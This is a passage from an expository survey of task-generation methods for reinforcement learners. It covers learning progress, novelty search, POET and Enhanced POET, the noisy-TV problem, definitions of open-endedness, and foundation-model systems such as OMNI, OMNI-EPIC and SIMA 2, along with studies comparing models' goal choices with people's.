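Both learners end with the same skill, but the one that forgot and relearned has twice the total absolute progress. Each further cycle of forgetting and relearning would add another 0.8. Counting only gains also inflates the total, by half as much per cycle. With signed progress, the loss cancels the later gain.

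A generator that planned ahead to maximize total absolute progress would therefore have an incentive to let the learner forget tasks and then teach them again. The greedy methods described here don't plan ahead. When performance on a task drops, they return to that task, which usually stops the drop. Pappalardo and colleagues interpret absolute progress as a way to predict where practice will help next, assuming the learner can regain a skill it has just lost. A generator can use absolute progress this way while its long-run objective is still signed progress. The incentive to allow forgetting would become a problem if a designer made the sum of absolute changes the objective itself, for instance by using it as the reward for a generator trained over many rounds.

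## Novelty

Regret, learnability and learning progress all depend on how well the learner performs. A generator can instead look for tasks that differ from earlier ones. To do this, it needs an archive of earlier tasks and a description, the set of features it compares. A new task's novelty is its distance from the archived tasks on those features.

### Distance from an archive

The standard formula comes from novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested on simulated robots. It is an evolutionary algorithm, meaning that it keeps a population of policies, copies the ones with the highest scores, makes random changes to the copies and repeats. A policy's score is the difference between its behavior and earlier behavior:

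ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new policy's behavior, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviors closest to it in the archive and the current population. The researcher chooses k and the distance measure. A behavior enters the archive permanently if its score is above a threshold.

Suppose we describe a maze robot's behavior by the point where it stops, and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With k = 2, a robot that stops at (1, 1) scores 1, because its two nearest neighbors are each 1 away. A robot that stops at (4, 0) scores 3.5, the average of 3 and 4. The second robot gets the higher score even if the goal is at (1, 1).

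Lehman and Stanley measured the novelty of behavior. A task generator measures the novelty of tasks, and some exploration methods reward a learner for novel observations. One kind of novelty can occur without the others. Two mazes with different walls may have the same best route, so a new task does not always lead to new behavior. A learner that stands still in front of a flickering screen gets new observations without doing anything new.

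For tasks, the crudest measure is 1/n, where n is the number of times the learner has practiced the task.

| Task | Times practiced | Novelty (1/n) |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 500 | 0.002 |
| Frontier | 50 | 0.02 |
| Near-copy | 50 | 0.02 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 0.02 |
| Distant | 5 | 0.2 |
| Impossible | 5 | 0.2 |

Distant and Impossible tie for first because the learner has rarely tried either. Measuring the distance between layouts wouldn't reliably separate them, since a single wall can make a maze impossible. It would help with Near-copy, which scores as high as Frontier here although it barely differs from an old task.

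A generator that always chose the task with the highest 1/n would first choose Distant and Impossible until each had 50 attempts, wasting 45 attempts on Impossible, which has no solution. It would then bring the five less practiced tasks up to 500 attempts each. After that, it would divide practice equally among all six, which in the long run is the same allocation as random drawing.

### POET's limits on difficulty

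POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, combines novelty with limits on difficulty. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it on a simulated two-legged robot that walks across obstacle courses. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained agent, and builds up a population of courses that each have their own agent. From time to time it adds new courses:

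1. The program selects courses on which the paired agent scores at least 200. (An agent solves a course if it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.) It makes 512 randomly altered copies of these courses, for example with wider gaps or higher stumps.
2. It runs the original course's agent on each copy and discards the copy if the score is below 50 or above 300.
3. It ranks the remaining copies by novelty. The description is the list of numbers that sets the obstacles, and novelty is the average distance to the five nearest courses, past or present.
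4. Starting with the most novel copy, it tries out all the current agents, assigns the best one to the copy and checks the limits again. Copies that pass join the population until the round's quota is full.

When the population exceeds its maximum size, the oldest courses move to the archive. According to one passage in the paper, the lowest-scoring copies enter first, but in the published algorithm the most novel copies enter first.

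Wang and colleagues call the limits in step 2 a minimal criterion. If rewards were only 1 or 0, this criterion would exclude both Impossible and Distant, like the solve-rate filter in language-model training. On walking courses, however, the robot earns reward for all the ground it covers, so an agent can score 50 on a course it can't finish. POET can therefore admit courses that no agent has solved yet. For the same reason, a course with an uncrossable gap near the end might pass. POET has no test for this, and such a course would stay until it became the oldest.

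### Moving agents between courses

POET trains each agent on its own course and regularly tests it on the others. If it does better on another course than that course's current agent, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of it replaces that agent. About half of these replacement attempts succeeded.

In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to move forward in a crouch. POET then put a copy of this agent on a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. When the upright agent moved back to the flat course, it eventually scored 349. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training and never learned to stand. Practice on the harder course thus improved performance on the easier one, a gain that a curriculum would miss if it only moved from easier to harder courses.

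Wang and colleagues then tried to solve POET's courses in other ways. They trained new agents directly on a course with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps. The best scores in five attempts were 18, 40 and 14. The agents had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because an agent that falls loses 100 points. They also tried a curriculum that started with flat ground and gradually added the target course's obstacles, with as much computing time as POET. It often solved courses in the easiest of three difficulty categories, but not in the two harder ones. Without transfers between courses, POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

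The comparison is biased toward POET because the targets were courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to reach a target chosen in advance. Their controls did not remove the novelty ranking, so the gains may come mostly from the difficulty limits and the transfers. ACCEL's results without a novelty bonus also suggest this.

### Comparing tasks by how agents rank on them

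POET's description of a course works only for obstacles that someone has already listed. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) replaced it in *Enhanced POET* with a measure that needs no knowledge of the terrain. They reasoned that a course is meaningfully new if it changes which agents do well.

To describe a course, the program runs every current and archived agent on it. It clips very low and very high scores, because they show only that the course is far too hard or too easy for that agent. It then replaces the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

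Suppose three agents get these scores, all within the clipping limits:

| Agent | Flat ground | Low stumps | High stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 290 | 120 | 60 |
| B | 250 | 150 | 90 |
| C | 210 | 180 | 150 |

Agent C walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps. The ranks of A, B and C are 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on flat ground, and −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on low stumps. The distance between these courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. The agents rank in the same order on high stumps as on low stumps, so the distance between those two courses is 0, even though high stumps are much harder.

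This measure would probably give Near-copy a low score, since agents that are good at gathering six pieces of wood should also be good at gathering seven. It still can't separate Distant from Impossible if every agent fails both, because there is no ranking to compare. Enhanced POET therefore keeps the minimal criterion. Its novelty scores also change with the population, since a new agent can reveal a difference between two courses on which the old agents ranked in the same order.

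On the original obstacle courses, the new measure led to the same variety and difficulty as the handmade description, but took 82% more computation. Unlike the handmade description, it works even where nobody knows what features to list. Wang and colleagues used it with a small neural network that sets the height of the ground at each point. The network can grow, so in principle it can produce any landscape.

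The test courses were again ones that POET had solved, taken from early, middle and late in each of five runs. Two standard training methods could solve the early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. This held whether they trained directly on the target course or started on flat ground and worked up gradually to the target's full height.

To measure whether a run keeps producing anything new, Wang and colleagues counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents so far and that some agent later solved. This excludes impossible courses, but a course can't be counted until an agent solves it. The count for the original POET leveled off after about 20,000 rounds because its few obstacle types allowed limited variation. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000 rounds, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues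 expect it to level off eventually too, when the robot has no new kinds of passable ground left to cross.

### The case for abandoning objectives

Lehman and Stanley wrote that novelty search has no explicit objective and also that it explicitly maximizes novelty. Both can be true if "objective" means a target outcome, such as reaching the end of a maze, rather than any quantity an algorithm increases.

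One premise is that rewarding closeness to a target can lead a search into a dead end. Their example is a finger trap, which tightens when the wearer pulls and loosens only when the wearer pushes inward. The walking agents that stopped in front of gaps support this premise, since any attempt to jump would at first have lowered their scores.

Lehman and Stanley add that the more ambitious the target, the harder it is to know the intermediate steps in advance. For example, few people would have prescribed stumps to improve the crouching robot's walking on flat ground. But these two premises are only reasons not to reward closeness to a fixed target. Regret and learning progress are objectives too, and neither rewards that.

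The argument also requires novelty to be a good substitute for the unknown steps. A new behavior may not lead toward the goal, so this works only if there are few enough behaviors to try them all. Lehman and Stanley argue that there often are, because many neural networks produce the same behavior. If a behavior is described by where a robot ends up in a maze, the search only has to cover the maze floor, and it will reach the goal along the way. A more detailed description would create many more behaviors to cover, although Lehman and Stanley report that their maze results held up when they added dimensions.

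The last premise in the argument for novelty search is that simple behaviors run out, so a search for new ones must become more complex. A robot can fall over in only so many ways before it has to take a step to do something different. In the experiments, however, the search also began with small networks and gradually enlarged them, so the progression from simple to complex came partly from how the algorithm changed the networks.

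In the experiments, novelty search solved misleading mazes in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. It also produced two-legged robots that walked significantly farther than those from a search that rewarded walking. This is good evidence that rewarding progress toward a goal can be a poor way to reach it. Lehman and Stanley recommend novelty search, though not as a cure-all, for problems where the goal is misleading, the possible behaviors are limited and there is an intuitive way to describe them.

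### Even coverage of a chosen space

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, argue that novelty search, which has no target, eventually acts like uniform random sampling of the behavior space, the set of all possible descriptions of behavior. This is useful because a program can't sample behaviors directly and can only change a policy and measure the resulting behavior.

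In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) reached a similar conclusion by looking at the whole archive instead of single policies. The scoring rule and the entry threshold push the archive to spread across the space while keeping its members apart, and Wiegand calls these two aims the search's objectives. In tests of a simplified version, the archive's coverage stopped improving even though the space had no boundaries.

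The archive is important for this result. According to Salehi et al. (2021), earlier work suggests that searches with an archive cover the space more evenly than those that compare policies only with the current population. Without an archive, a novelty-based search can also return to behaviors it has already left behind.

We can predict that novelty search will move toward an even spread over the behavior space, but not which behavior will come next. Whether or not that spread counts as a goal, its content depends almost entirely on the description used to define the space. For example, if a generator covers gap widths from 0 to 10 evenly, half of its gaps will be narrower than 5. If the description uses the square of the width instead, half will be narrower than about 7.1, so the learner will practice more on wide gaps. If the description leaves out gaps, nothing pushes the generator to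 vary them. *Desperately Searching for Something* (Bowman and Grindrod, 2022) makes the related point that someone has to decide which space to search, and why.

Bowman and Grindrod doubt that uniform random sampling is the right comparison, because a search that records where it has been should do better than one that doesn't. But they found that covering the space evenly quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. In six dimensions, small balls placed around each archived point filled about 0.5% of the space, while the best possible arrangement fills 37%.

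Novelty search may have lasting effects besides covering the behavior space evenly. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) suggest that after the search has reached the edges of that space, it continues to favor policies whose mutated copies behave in varied ways. Two archives could then cover the same behaviors but contain policies that differ in how easily mutation changes their behavior.

### The noisy television

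Random events are a problem for any measure of novelty that treats each outcome as new. The standard example is a television that shows unpredictable pictures. Suppose a learner's reward for each picture is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the learner assigned to that picture in advance. If there are 1,024 equally likely pictures, a learner that knows the probabilities still gets 10 bits per picture, however long it watches. It gets 0 bits for walking down a corridor it can predict perfectly. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that even with a perfect model, the average reward equals the event's entropy, so the learner seeks out the most random events.

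The problem persists with newer methods. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested learners in a simple world with a noisy television in one room. A learner given a bonus for unfamiliar observations spent two to four times as long in that room as a learner trained to reach a goal, and it kept going back after it had found the goal. The television lowered the first learner's success rate by about 11% and the other's by 8%, so the main harm was wasted time.

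One proposed remedy is to ignore anything the learner's actions don't affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this fails if the learner has a remote control, because its actions then change the picture. Schmidhuber's remedy, rewarding learning progress, avoids the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new method of this kind but still calls the general problem unsolved.

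Task generators can have the same problem. Two mazes, each with 50 randomly placed walls, differ on average in about 70 of their 169 tiles. If novelty is the number of differing tiles, nearly every random maze counts as very new, while a good maze with a small but useful change counts as almost a copy. If mazes are instead compared by the length of their shortest route, most random mazes count as similar. The novelty of Coin toss also depends on how the task is described. Under 1/n, its novelty falls with practice because every toss counts as the same task. If the description included the results of 100 tosses, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ versions of the task, and nearly every attempt would count as new.

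### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, use the television to define open-endedness, the capacity to go on producing interesting things indefinitely. In their definition, a system produces a series of artifacts, which can be tasks, policies or anything else, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended to that observer if it meets two conditions:

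- **Novelty:** for any fixed t, and any later artifact T, there is a still later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** for any artifact T, seeing more of the earlier artifacts lowers the error, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Learnability here concerns the observer's predictions and is a different quantity from p(1 − p).

As a simple case, let the error be T − t:

| Artifacts seen | Error on artifact 4 | Error on artifact 5 | Error on artifact 6 |
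|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors increase along each row, so the system is novel, and decrease down each column, so it is learnable. An observer watching television static eventually learns how random the picture is. After that, the average error is the same for every future picture, so the static is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the observer may keep seeing something new, but earlier channels don't help to predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

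Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them, but an engineering student would find them both novel and learnable. The error measure also matters because it determines which features the observer tries to predict. A series of increasingly intricate mazes with sealed goals, which no learner could solve, could qualify as open-ended if the observer predicts wall layouts, but not if the observer predicts the skills a learner gains from the mazes. The definition therefore does not specify what is worth producing, much as novelty search leaves the description to the researcher.

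Hughes and colleagues consider POET open-ended to a human observer, but only for a limited time. Its random changes make later courses hard to predict, but each change is small, so seeing a course's ancestors helps an observer predict it. They reach a similar conclusion about AdA, an agent trained on tasks selected from 25 billion variants in a simulated 3D world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training because the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network were limited.

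Later work has applied the definition to systems that don't seek novelty directly. *ROTATE* (2025) uses regret to train an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, and argues that its method meets both conditions. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition but places many current systems on a continuum between static and fully open-ended.

Other researchers consider the definition insufficient. *TerraLingua* (2026) studied a simulated society of language-model agents that create artifacts. Two settings produced more novel but less complex artifacts than the standard setting. They scored 0.63 and 0.60 on a combined measure of complexity, compared with 0.68 for the standard setting. The paper attributes the extra novelty mostly to noise, since few of these artifacts led to later ones. It concludes that open-endedness also requires artifacts to persist,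 build on one another and grow more complex. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) argues that the field still lacks a rigorous definition and proposes one.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) points out that Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by a system's output. It instead judges a system by whether it can revise its own basic concepts and its criteria for success. By that standard, Enhanced POET is limited because it can generate new terrain but can't change what counts as solving a course. Hughes and colleagues suggest building a stand-in for the human observer into the system. They propose using foundation models for this because simple formulas such as prediction error don't match well with what people find interesting.

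## Interestingness judged by a foundation model

Novelty formulas don't separate useful differences from trivial ones, so some generators use a foundation model to judge interestingness instead. A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-4, trained on a very broad collection of text or other data. People constantly write about what they find worthwhile or dull, and *OMNI* (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness; Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model trained on this writing should have learned a usable sense of both.

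The method addresses a weakness of learning progress, which is that it counts near-copies of familiar tasks as much as new skills. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns and never tries anything else. They call a task interesting if, roughly, it is worth learning and different enough from earlier ones. They give no formula because earlier formulas produced pathological results when systems optimized them.

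### Progress multiplied by a label

In OMNI's original form, the researchers supply a fixed list of tasks. At regular intervals during training, the program updates the chance of practicing each one:

1. It tests the learner on every task and calculates absolute learning progress, using two moving averages as Kanitscheider and colleagues did.
2. It asks a language model which tasks are interesting, given what the learner can already do.
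3. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and leaves the other weights alone.
4. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities.

In the six-task example, suppose Mastered is gathering six pieces of wood and Near-copy is gathering seven. Frontier and Near-copy both have absolute progress of 0.2. If the model labels only Near-copy boring, its weight falls to 0.0002 and Frontier keeps its 0.2. Frontier then gets 99.9% of the practice instead of half. The other four tasks have a weight of 0 under either label, because the learner's success on them isn't changing. (OMNI also magnifies progress at low success rates and standardizes the scores, which this example leaves out.)

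The penalty is large but finite, so enough near-copies can still crowd out everything else. The table shows Frontier's share of practice when the list also contains many near-copies, each with progress of 0.2.

| Near-copies on the list | Frontier's share, progress alone | Frontier's share, OMNI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90 | 1.1% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9% |

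To label the tasks, the program first marks the unlabeled task with the highest success rate as interesting. It then asks the language model which of the remaining tasks are boring given those already labeled interesting, and repeats both steps until every task has a label. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, "collect wood" might come first, and the model would then label collecting two to ten pieces of wood as boring. A task therefore counts as interesting if no similar task comes before it, and the order depends on the learner's current success rates.

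The model can lower a task's weight but can't raise it. Distant has no measured progress, so the agent doesn't practice it, however interesting the model rates it. Zhang and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent has learned to handle delicate objects but has never managed to peel an egg. The agent has no measured progress on that task, although it may only need more attempts. They suggest having the model judge progress as well, and say that preliminary results are promising.

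### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

For the Crafter test, Zhang and colleagues removed the survival part of the game and kept the other 15 original tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, which they called interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, which ask for the same things in larger numbers, and 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks, on which the program always recorded failure. A generator that follows learning progress could choose the boring tasks over the interesting ones, while one that samples uniformly would waste time on the extremely challenging ones.

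They trained learners ten times with each method, for 100 million steps, and counted a task as learned if the success rate was at least 20%. The table gives medians.

| Measure | Uniform sampling | Progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Average success on all 105 | 3% | 42% | 56% |
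| Average success on the 15 | 10% | 52% | 78% |

BabyAI is a grid world in which the learner follows written instructions. Each task was a sequence of one to five instructions of four types: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, or put one object next to another. This gives 1,364 tasks. Learners mastered a median of one task with uniform sampling, four with learning progress alone and eight with OMNI. Average success across all 1,364 tasks was below 1% with every method, because most tasks were too hard.

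The researchers decided which tasks were interesting and built a system to favor them, so the scores on interesting tasks partly reflect their choices. The results on all 105 tasks are better evidence, because they count boring and interesting tasks equally. Subtracting the medians suggests that OMNI's learners mastered about 68 boring tasks, compared with 46 for learning progress alone, even though OMNI gave those tasks very little weight. This is probably because advanced items in Crafter require the learner to gather basic materials many times. A learner that practices making an iron pickaxe also practices collecting several pieces of wood, but the reverse isn't true.

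To test the language model's labels, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an oracle that they built to label tasks correctly. Learners did about equally well with both, and only one of the statistical comparisons showed a significant difference. So, at least for training, the model reproduced the researchers' division of the tasks almost perfectly. The test doesn't show whether other people would have divided the tasks the same way.

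### How much of the taste was in the prompt

The prompts make the oracle result less surprising. For Crafter, the researchers gave GPT-3 three worked examples. In one, the learner can already collect wood. The example labels collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting and every other task, including collecting three drinks, as interesting. The other examples follow the same pattern with iron pickaxes and placed stones. GPT-3 could do well by applying one rule: a task is boring if it only changes the number in a task the learner can already do. The researchers had also made the 90 boring tasks by changing only the number in other tasks.

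The BabyAI prompt for GPT-4 also included examples in which any recombination of known instructions is boring and any task with a new type of action is interesting. A learner that can open doors and go to objects therefore gets little practice at doing one after the other.

Some people would disagree with that rule, since combining two skills can be hard. The later system OMNI-EPIC treated combinations differently. After one learner crossed a bridge with gaps and another crossed one with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both. Its developers present this as a good example of building on earlier tasks. The two systems therefore defined "interesting" differently, although both relied on human notions of interestingness encoded in a model.

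Zhang and colleagues also tested OMNI in Crafter with other kinds of boring task. Some combined two interesting tasks, and others renamed an existing task, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". OMNI again did significantly better than learning progress alone. A language model can tell that two descriptions refer to the same task, which is a clear advantage over the novelty formulas.

### Proposing tasks in a kitchen

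A program can't measure progress on every task if there are infinitely many. Zhang and colleagues therefore built another version for AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen, in which GPT-4 proposes the tasks. The program gives GPT-4 a list of tasks the learner does well and a list of tasks it has tried but can't yet do. GPT-4 suggests three new tasks that should be learnable and interesting, and writes each as a series of conditions that the program can check. For a learner that could only find an apple, a knife and a potato, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. The program then uses learning progress to set how often the learner practices each task on the growing list.

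This prompt contained no examples, so the judgments depended more on the model itself. Learners learned a median of 13 tasks with OMNI, 2 when the program added random tasks and followed learning progress, and 0 with uniform sampling. A task counted as learned if the success rate was above 60%.

It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from interestingness. The random tasks could require up to ten conditions in a row. One required the learner to pick up and break an egg, put a potato in the sink and slice the bread. GPT-4's proposals were often much easier, and each learner faced only tasks sampled by its own method. A generator that proposed short, dull tasks might also have beaten the random ones. The experiment shows that a language model can propose feasible tasks, but testing whether it can pick interesting ones would require a comparison with equally easy tasks that were not selected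 for interest.

### OMNI-EPIC

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended this approach so that the language model writes the whole task, including the simulated world and the reward. EPIC stands for Environments Programmed in Code. The system runs through the following loop:

1. **Archive.** The program stores every task as a description and Python code, and records whether a learner succeeded. The archive starts with three descriptions written by the researchers.
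2. **Proposal.** The program picks an archived task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting.
3. **Code.** A language model turns the description into code for PyBullet, a physics simulator. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five tries to fix it.
4. **Judgment.** Another query asks whether the finished task is interesting compared with the most similar tasks in the archive. The program discards the task if the answer is no.
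5. **Training.** A simulated robot with six actions learns the task by reinforcement learning. It starts from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
6. **Success check.** Code written by a language model decides whether the robot succeeded. After a failure, the model can revise the task, for example by simplifying the world or changing the reward. If the robot still fails after a set number of tries, the task enters the archive as a failure.

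The program checks each task twice because the language model can't read the whole archive at once. A proposal may seem new compared with the few tasks in the prompt but closely resemble another task in the archive. Faldor and colleagues also argue that judging a task is often easier for a model than inventing one, and compare the second check to a researcher searching the literature after having an idea.

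Unlike the original OMNI, this version does not calculate learning progress. The model uses lists of past successes and failures to infer what is learnable. In one run, a robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, and later tasks with platforms left out pushing. Another robot failed on ground with obstacles, so the system produced a similar course with fewer obstacles. The system makes these adjustments without a numerical target for difficulty.

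### What the OMNI-EPIC experiments measured

Training a robot on every task is slow, so Faldor and colleagues first ran the loop for 200 iterations without training and assumed that every task could be solved. None of the starting tasks had moving objects, but later ones included moving platforms, buttons, levers and moving obstacles. The tasks included kicking balls, delivering objects and crossing different terrain. Some groups of tasks were similar. For example, several required the robot to fetch an object and bring it back, but differed in the surroundings, the number of objects and the time limit. Faldor and colleagues consider these interesting variations, though a stricter judge might have called some of them near-copies.

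They then did five shorter runs that included training. In one, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interestingness check rejected 1. If that run is typical, the check discards few tasks, and most of the selection happens when the model writes its proposals.

Two reduced versions of the system tested which parts mattered. One lacked the archive, and the other lacked both the request for interesting tasks in the prompt and the later interestingness check. The variety measure converted each task's description and code into a list of numbers, projected these lists onto a plane, and counted the grid squares that contained at least one task. Over three untrained runs per method, the full system filled significantly more squares than either reduced version. This is reasonably independent evidence that the interestingness prompts increased variety, because the measure doesn't rely on a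 model's opinion. However, it measures distance between descriptions, so it has the same limits as other novelty formulas.

The other measure was Enhanced POET's count of suitably difficult tasks that the system eventually solved, restricted to tasks that a foundation model rated as interesting compared with those already solved. The full system scored significantly higher than both reduced versions over five runs with training, and its count was still rising at the end. This comparison is partly circular, because a system that prompts a model for interesting tasks should do well when a model rates how interesting they are, even if people would find them dull.

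The only human ratings came from fifty participants, who judged whether the robots had completed their tasks but not whether the tasks were interesting. They agreed with the automatic success check 72.7% of the time. If the participants were right, the check was wrong on more than a quarter of the judgments. Such errors affect the generator as well as the learner, because a task wrongly marked as completed enters the archive as a skill to build on.

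Each robot in these experiments learned a single task, and Faldor and colleagues present no evidence that what it learned carried over to other tasks. So the results concern the variety of tasks more than the ability of any one learner. The researchers also can't rule out that the model was repeating tasks from its training data, though they searched online for the same environments and found none.

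### Systems that keep part of the idea

Later systems often still use a language model to write tasks but choose among them by other means. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a model write new versions of Craftax, the survival game that Pappalardo and colleagues also used. They wanted one learner to get better at the ordinary game. In their view, earlier code-writing systems treated each new world as a separate challenge and didn't build up a sequence.

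Their program starts from an earlier level that the learner solves at least half the time. If that level already has variants, the learner must solve them less than a quarter of the time. Among such levels, the program prefers those with high learnability, p(1 − p). The language model reads a description of the chosen level and the learner's results, then writes a new version. It can change the map, the starting equipment and even the rules of combat. A fifth of training is always in the ordinary game. The program also uses learnability to choose old levels for replay, and it never asks a model to rate how interesting a level is.

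The learner needed a large bonus for reaching a level's goal, because Craftax also gives small rewards for things like eating and collecting materials. Without the bonus, the learner pursued those small rewards and ignored the goal, so the language model couldn't tell whether a level was too hard or the learner wasn't trying to solve it. The bonus is at least twice the learner's recent average return in the ordinary game, so it stays attractive as the learner improves.

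With this method, the learner's average return was 17% higher than with the best alternative. The learner also had some success at late-game combat, where earlier methods had none. Results improved when the researchers used a more capable language model. These results support using models to write tasks, but they provide little evidence about how well models judge interestingness, because the researchers measured improvement on the ordinary game.

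Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 relies more on foundation models. The agent is built on Gemini, the company's foundation model, and plays three-dimensional video games with a simulated keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a self-improvement loop in which one model sets tasks, another is the agent, and a third scores the attempts. The paper cites OMNI as a precedent for asking models to propose new and interesting tasks at the edge of an agent's ability. Using tasks and rewards from Gemini, the agent learned new skills in unfamiliar environments, including worlds that another model generated.

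| System | Source of tasks | What decides which tasks get practice | What checks success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI in Crafter and BabyAI | Researchers' list | Learning progress and a model's label | The game |
| OMNI in the kitchen | Foundation model | Learning progress on the model's proposals | Conditions the model writes |
| OMNI-EPIC | Foundation model | The model's proposal and a later check | Code the model writes |
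| Dreaming in Code | Foundation model | Learnability | The game, for goals the model sets |
| SIMA 2 | Foundation model | The task-setting model | A scoring model |

When models both write the tasks and check success, the same error can affect both steps and go unnoticed. A model with incorrect information about how a door works might generate an impossible task and then accept a wrong solution. A game engine or a measured success rate provides information that doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

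### Do models choose goals as people do?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether OMNI's choices helped a learner, not whether they matched human judgment, although the system's name implies that the model stands in for it. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared language models' choices with humans' directly in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They point out that systems such as OMNI-EPIC assume that models can replace human judgments of interest, and that nobody had checked this with a controlled comparison over time.

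They used data from 175 people who had played a computer game about brewing potions. Each of the six potions had a fixed but unknown recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. Some recipes shared parts with others, so learning one could help with another. In each round, a player chose a potion, picked the ingredients and found out whether the recipe was right. After 12 practice rounds with assigned potions, players had 144 rounds of free choice. They then took a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. Players received nothing extra for learning recipes, so their choices reflected mostly their own interest.

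Five models played a text version 50 times each: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. The surprise test matters because a player can do well in the free rounds without learning much. For example, someone who finds one recipe and repeats it 144 times gets every round right but knows how to make only one potion in six.

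GPT-5 and Qwen3 came close to this pattern. In the free rounds, they brewed the potion they had chosen more often than people did, but they did much worse on the test. People were right 40% of the time in the free rounds and 64% of the time on the six potions in the test. Claude did poorly throughout, though it improved when the researchers retold the game as learning acrobatic moves. Gemini was nearly perfect on the test.

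The models also chose differently from people. People picked an easy, two-ingredient potion 61% of the time, while GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3 picked easy potions more often. People chose the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time. Most models repeated their choice more often than that, but Centaur did so less often. Most models also favored the first potion on the list, although list position has nothing to do with learning. GPT-5 showed no preference for position, and Qwen3 preferred later potions.

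Molinaro and colleagues also used entropy to measure how evenly players spread their choices. With six potions, the maximum is ln 6, or about 1.79. People averaged 1.67, so they practiced nearly all the potions. Most models scored lower, including Gemini, which was otherwise the most similar to people. Runs of the same model also differed less from each other than people did.

In follow-up tests, asking the models to reason step by step or to act as human participants helped only a little. The overall result did not change when the potions were replaced with invented words, or when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played the same on-screen version as the people. In a separate game with different goals, most models again differed from people, though Gemini was similar to them.

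These findings apply to OMNI only indirectly. In the potion game, a model chose goals for itself and had to remember what it had tried. OMNI's model reads a summary of what another system can do, labels the remaining tasks, and is prompted to aim for as many different skills as possible. OMNI also can't keep sampling a mastered task heavily, because learning progress on it is 0. OMNI-EPIC and other systems without a measured score lack that protection. If their models tend to return to familiar, easy goals, only the wording of the prompt counters that tendency.

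Molinaro and colleagues add that a model's judgments don't always need to match people's. A task no person would have chosen might still teach a learner something. A designer who cares only about the learner's results can measure those directly, as Zhang and colleagues did. Agreement with people matters more when the designer wants tasks that people would value, or when nobody can measure the benefit until much later.

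### Judging research ideas

Interestingness is harder to judge in research than in a game, because the value of a project may not be clear for years. Several 2026 studies examined "research taste", the ability to judge which questions and methods are worth pursuing. None of them tested a task generator, but they show how models judge when the answer can't be checked quickly.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark in which models choose between proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals, most of them in response to questions based on real projects. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only the 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

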